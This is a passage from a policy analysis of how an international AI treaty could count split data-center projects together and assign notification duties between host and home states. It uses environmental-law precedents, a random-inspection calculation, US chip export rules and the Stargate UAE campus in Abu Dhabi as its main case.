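Environmental law has dealt with the same problem for decades. Under the main permit program of the US Clean Air Act, regulators count several facilities as one source of pollution if they belong to the same broad industry, are under common control, and are on contiguous or adjacent land. Facilities owned by two companies with the same parent can therefore count as one source, so a similar rule for data centers would help against splitting a project among legal owners.

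The requirement that sites be on adjacent land would exclude most multi-site computing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had counted a gas plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over some 43 square miles, as one source because they worked together. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, so a working relationship was not enough. By that standard, Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia would be separate. An AI agreement could keep the test of common control and drop the adjacency requirement.

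The EPA also has a policy on phasing, which combines changes to a plant if they are substantially related but presumes that changes at least three years apart are not. A similar presumption in an AI agreement would have treated Gilroy's phases as separate projects, because Amazon planned to build them four to seven years apart. A short period lets a builder stay below the threshold by waiting between phases, while a long one combines projects that have little to do with each other. The presumption is unnecessary if the builder's plans already show the later phase, as Amazon's did.

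The European Court of Justice has focused on whether splitting defeats the purpose of a law. An EU directive requires governments to assess the environmental effects of certain projects, and lets them set size thresholds for assessing some types. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the court ruled that a government using such thresholds must ensure that developers can't escape assessment by splitting projects. Ireland had set area thresholds for activities such as peat extraction without considering the combined effect of several projects.

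In *Commission v Spain* (2004), the court treated a 13-kilometer section of railway as part of a 251-kilometer line. It reasoned that authorities could otherwise divide any long line into short sections and assess none of them properly. The court applied the same reasoning in *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten* (2009) to a power line between Italy and Austria. Only about 7 kilometers were in Austria, below the 15-kilometer threshold, but about 41 more were in Italy. The court held that Austria had to count the whole line. A treaty could likewise require two host states to add together the parts of one AI project on their territories.

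These rulings depend on a court whose decisions bind the governments concerned, and the parties to an AI agreement might not accept such a court. Court cases also take longer than construction, so negotiators would find the rulings more useful as a source of wording than as a way to settle disputes.

One option is an anti-avoidance clause, which would treat separate sites as one project if avoiding notice was a main purpose of dividing them. That purpose would be hard to prove, because the company or government that divided the project would hold the evidence. A builder could nearly always cite another reason, such as a limited grid connection, cheaper land or uncertain demand. A presumption based on visible facts would be easier to use. For example, sites with the same parent company or main tenant could count as one project if work on them began within five years of each other, unless the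 host state showed that they would operate separately. This would put the burden of proof on the host state, which has access to the records.

### National totals and random checks

A state that wanted to hide a project could fail to apply the aggregation rule. Other states would then need some information about sites below the threshold. Each party could declare its total AI capacity once a year, broken down by site size into bands such as 25 to 50 MW, 50 to 75 MW and 75 to 100 MW. An unusually high total in the band just below 100 MW would suggest that projects were being kept under the threshold, although it could not show which sites were parts of the same project. States could also compare the totals with records of chip sales.

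Estimates of national capacity are too imprecise to reveal a single divided project. If a country had 5 GW of AI data centers, the four sites in the example would make up 6 percent of its capacity. To notice that those sites were missing, outsiders would need to estimate the national total with an error smaller than that, and Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more. The comparison would be better at detecting a government or industry that routinely divided projects.

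Random checks can find individual sites. Suppose a country lists 400 sites below the threshold, four of which belong to one divided project, and inspectors visit 40 chosen at random each year. The chance that they visit at least one of the four is:

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397) = 34 percent

With a new random selection each year, the chance rises to 72 percent after three years. Dividing the project further makes a visit more likely. With ten listed sites, the chance would be about 65 percent in the first year. Inspectors would still have to recognize that the site was part of a larger project by examining its outside network connections and asking who used the chips.

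Random selection also works only for sites on the list, so a host state would have to record data centers well below the notification threshold, perhaps down to 25 MW. This record could be brief and annual, with no advance notice, so it would add little work for the owners of small sites. A state that left a site off the list would be concealing it, and other states could challenge that more easily than a claim that four sites are separate projects.

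## Stargate UAE: whether the host state or the builder's home state should notify

A host state can list every data center on its territory, but foreign companies may plan a site, supply its chips and use most of its computing power. A treaty therefore has to settle whether the notice comes from the host state, the home state of a company behind the project, or both.

Stargate UAE, a large cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, is a good case for comparing these options. Emirati companies are building it, American companies plan to run it, and it depends on American chips.

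### The project in December 2026

In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the start of work on a 1 GW data center, the first part of a planned 5 GW campus. The Emirati AI company G42 would lead the project with American partners.

Almost 19 months later, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the facility was entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation. So operating capacity was probably still close to zero. If the 200 MW is IT power and the chips are GB300s, the two buildings have room for about 82,000 chips, or 207,000 H100-equivalents.

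| Role | Company | Based in |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | G42 | UAE |
| Builder | Khazna, part of G42 | UAE |
| Planned operators | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Chip supplier | NVIDIA | United States |
| Other partners | Cisco and SoftBank | United States and Japan |

The expected users include Emirati government agencies and companies. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In return for American chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

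Exporters need a US license to send advanced chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. Under the assumptions above, that many chips would use about 85 MW of IT power. Filling the first 200 MW would take further approvals, either for G42 or for American companies working there.

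| Date | What became known | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The plan for 1 GW, then 5 GW | Both governments and the public |
| November 2025 | The number of chips that G42 could buy | Both governments and the public |
| April 2026 | The site's location, near Al Dhafra Air Base | Iran, which published a map |
| September 2026 | The likely move of later phases to other sites | Emirati officials, at least one US official and then the public |
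| December 2026 | The completion of two buildings | The public |

The public record does not show which government heard of the project first. The UAE controlled the land and had close ties to the builder, while the United States decided whether the chips could be exported. Both governments probably knew the main facts well before May 2025, because they had negotiated a technology partnership that covered the campus.

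### What makes a state the home state

The builder of Stargate UAE is Emirati, so the UAE is both the host state and the builder's home state. A rule requiring the builder's home state to notify would therefore not apply to the United States. The United States would owe notice only if the rule also covered the home states of companies that operate or rent the chips.

Many data centers involve even more countries, for ordinary business reasons. A company builds where it can get land and electricity, and may form a subsidiary there to hold permits or pay local taxes. It may borrow from lenders in other countries. Its customers can be almost anywhere, because they use the chips over a network.

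A data center in Norway shows how widely these places can differ. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British company Nscale supplied the chips to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A notice that named only the direct customer would have identified a Singaporean company and omitted its Chinese parent.

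The place of registration would be a poor test too. ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, but its top holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. The 2024 US proposal relied on registration and covered American companies' foreign branches, but it did not mention their subsidiaries.

A financier's home state is also unsuitable as the main test for who should notify. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports talks about regional funds joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If the funds invest, they will own part of a company that uses data centers in many countries, without necessarily controlling any of them. A lender can also sell its loan to a buyer in another state, which would move the duty to that state without changing anything at the site.

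A treaty could define the home state as the state where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. That state would have to give notice when the company builds or owns a site above the threshold, owns most of the site's chips, or contracts to use at least 100 MW of the site's capacity. If a joint venture has no majority owner, the home states of its large partners would share the duty.

Under this definition, Stargate UAE would have two home states if OpenAI or Oracle controlled at least 100 MW. The Norwegian contract would not make China a home state, because 2,000 B200s need only about 6 MW. That result is reasonable for a treaty about large data centers, but a government worried about who uses advanced chips would want a much lower threshold.

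### The US chip rule of November 2026

The United States set such a limit in an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the data center will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

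The rule closes a gap in earlier controls. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a license to receive advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. But the same company could rent chips that someone else owned. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau decided that export rules did not cover cloud computing.

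According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 of the amended regulations sets the threshold at more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). US export rules calculate this score as:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The rules use a chip's highest score, which for a GB300 is about 60,000 at its 4-bit speed, so 200 GB300s reach it. The H100s would need roughly 1.5 MW of facility power and the GB300s roughly 0.7 MW.

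The threshold applies to the computing a data center provides to the restricted companies, not to its total size. A 100 MW site filled with GB300s would reach it by renting less than 1 percent of its chips to a Chinese company. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway score about 72 million, six times the threshold.

ByteDance's chips might still be exempt, because the rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of a shop or social network. Those chips could also train a language model, so this exemption has the same weakness as a separate threshold for inference.

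Other parts of the rule would be useful in a treaty. The rule adds together the computing in "linked data centers", which share work over a network as one system. It also applies if a data center starts serving a restricted company after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already providing this much computing have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

The rule does not require anyone to inform other states. The US government would learn about a site only if a supplier or operator knew about the customer and applied for a license. A data center that used only Huawei chips might never appear in an application. The Bureau plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with import restrictions and other penalties, which suggests it expects to need host governments' help.

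### The case for the host state

The host state grants the permits, controls the land and can let inspectors in. It can also stop construction if a company refuses to answer its questions. Nuclear safeguards require the host state to supply design information for similar reasons. Every ordinary site has one host state, so requiring that state to notify would normally produce a single notice for each project.

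The UAE would be well placed to describe the Abu Dhabi campus. It could give the location and planned power, and could require G42 to name the main tenants. Even if the treaty did not cover a tenant's home state, the UAE could make disclosure a condition of using the site.

The UAE government's close relationship with the builder, G42, is also a reason to doubt that it would give full notice. The official who controls G42 is responsible for national security, so the government could know everything about the project and still have a strong interest in withholding that information. A regulator independent of G42 would have less reason to protect the company.

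The UAE also has a serious security concern. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the country and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE was a possible target. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials have since considered air defenses and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains.

Iran published the present site's location without receiving any notice, so keeping it secret would achieve little. Secrecy would be more valuable for new underground sites. The host could give the coordinates of those sites only to the treaty's inspectors and tell other states the region and planned power. That would make independent checks harder but still put the sites on record.

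The war has also changed the plan. Four of Reuters' sources expected the 5 GW project to become a network of data centers across the country, although G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned. A notice filed in May 2025 would have listed all 5 GW at one location. If the project is split up, the host state would have to replace that notice with one for each new site, linked to the original so that other states did not count the same capacity twice.

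### The case for the home state

A company may compare sites in several countries before it applies for a permit in any of them. Its home state could require it to report at that stage, or at least when it committed to one site. The host state might not learn of the plan until later. The home state can also punish the parent company, whose main offices and senior staff are usually within its reach.

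A home-state duty would matter most if the host state had not joined the treaty. If only host states owed notice, a company could avoid the treaty by building in a country outside it. A duty on the state where the company is headquartered would still apply.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025, is a close precedent. If a company had a broad authorization to move chips between countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security required it to give 60 days' notice of any planned construction or installation of a data center in a country that it had not included in an earlier notice. A second site in the same country might therefore not have required notice. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so it shows only that officials considered such a duty workable.

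Sixty days would also be short for a treaty. At Abu Dhabi, notice at the start of work came almost 19 months before the first buildings were ready. A home state's main advantage is early knowledge, and to use it the state would have to require notice when the company committed to the project.

Investment rules offer another precedent for a state requiring its own investors to report what they do abroad. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposes new rules for a program under which Americans must notify the government of certain investments in foreign companies that work on sensitive technology. The original rules let investors file this notice up to 30 days after a deal closes. The program is aimed mainly at China, so an American investment in an Emirati data center would usually fall outside it.

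But a home state cannot let inspectors into another country. The host may also forbid a company from disclosing a site's location or power supply, in which case the company could not obey both governments. In a war, the United States might be reluctant to reveal a site that its partner wanted to hide.

### Two notices for the same site

If both states gave notice, others could compare the notices. The host would know most about the buildings and their electricity, while the home state could find out more about the tenant and its plans. Inspectors could then ask about any differences between the two notices.

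The benefit depends on whether the two governments obtain their information separately. Suppose each fails to report 20 percent of sites. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same site is:

0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent

If the United States and the UAE both rely on the same company for their information, the chance could be close to 20 percent. They are also partners in the Abu Dhabi project, so China might regard two matching notices from them as little better than one.

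Nuclear safeguards offer a useful model for dividing the reporting between two states. Under the Additional Protocol, an optional extension of a state's safeguards agreement, the supplier state reports exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter, and the importing state confirms the details if the IAEA asks. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to chip exports, so that inspectors could compare the exporter's reports with the chip numbers in the host's later notices.

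Double notification would also cause errors. Someone who added up both states' figures for the campus would get 10 GW instead of 5 GW. The two states might also report different figures that were both correct. At a PUE of 1.4, the UAE might report 280 MW of facility power for the first two buildings while the United States reported 200 MW of IT power.

The word "phase" is also unreliable. The Commerce Department used "Phase 1" for the whole 1 GW data center, but a photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj 2026) describes the first phase as complete with only 200 MW built, so two officials could use the same word for capacities that differ by a factor of five.

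A common identification number and form would prevent most of these problems. The host's notice could count toward capacity totals, and the home state's notice would refer to it without adding to them. If the power figures in the two notices differed by more than, say, 10 percent, both states would have to explain the difference within 30 days. Two notices would take more work than one, but the extra work would be small for projects that cost billions of dollars.

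### Three combinations of parties

The table applies the rule to Stargate UAE, assuming that American companies control enough of it to make the United States a home state.

| Parties to the treaty | Who would notify | What could remain unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE and the United States | Both | Facts that both governments hide, and changes of use that neither notices |
| Only the UAE | The UAE | The American companies' sites in other countries, and plans that they have not yet brought to the UAE |
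| Only the United States | The United States | Emirati projects without a large American tenant, and whatever only inspectors on the site could find |

If the UAE and the United States were both parties, the UAE would send the main notice and allow inspections, and the United States would add what OpenAI and Oracle had reported. A third-country tenant renting 20 MW would not oblige its home state to notify, so the host's notice should list the ultimate parent of every large customer, even those below 100 MW.

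If the UAE were a party and the United States were not, other states could learn almost as much about the site itself. Inspectors could visit it and ask G42 about the tenants. They would have more trouble telling whether the chips were part of the same training run as a data center in Texas, because they could examine only the Emirati end of the connection. The United States would also have no treaty duty to share its export records.

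The gaps would be largest if only the United States were a party. It could report the part of the project that American companies planned to use, but might know less about the rest of the 5 GW campus. Khazna's other projects could go unreported, including a 100 MW data center that Nagraj reports the company is due to deliver in Ajman, another emirate. If no American company built, owned or rented a large part of that site, the United States would owe no notice of it.

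Other states could use satellites to check an American notice about Abu Dhabi, at least for buildings above ground. They would have no right to inspect the chips or the power equipment. The United States could partly make up for this by requiring foreign buyers to permit disclosure and inspection as a condition of an export license. The UAE has already accepted security and reporting conditions to obtain American chips. A host state that could buy enough chips elsewhere would have less reason to agree.
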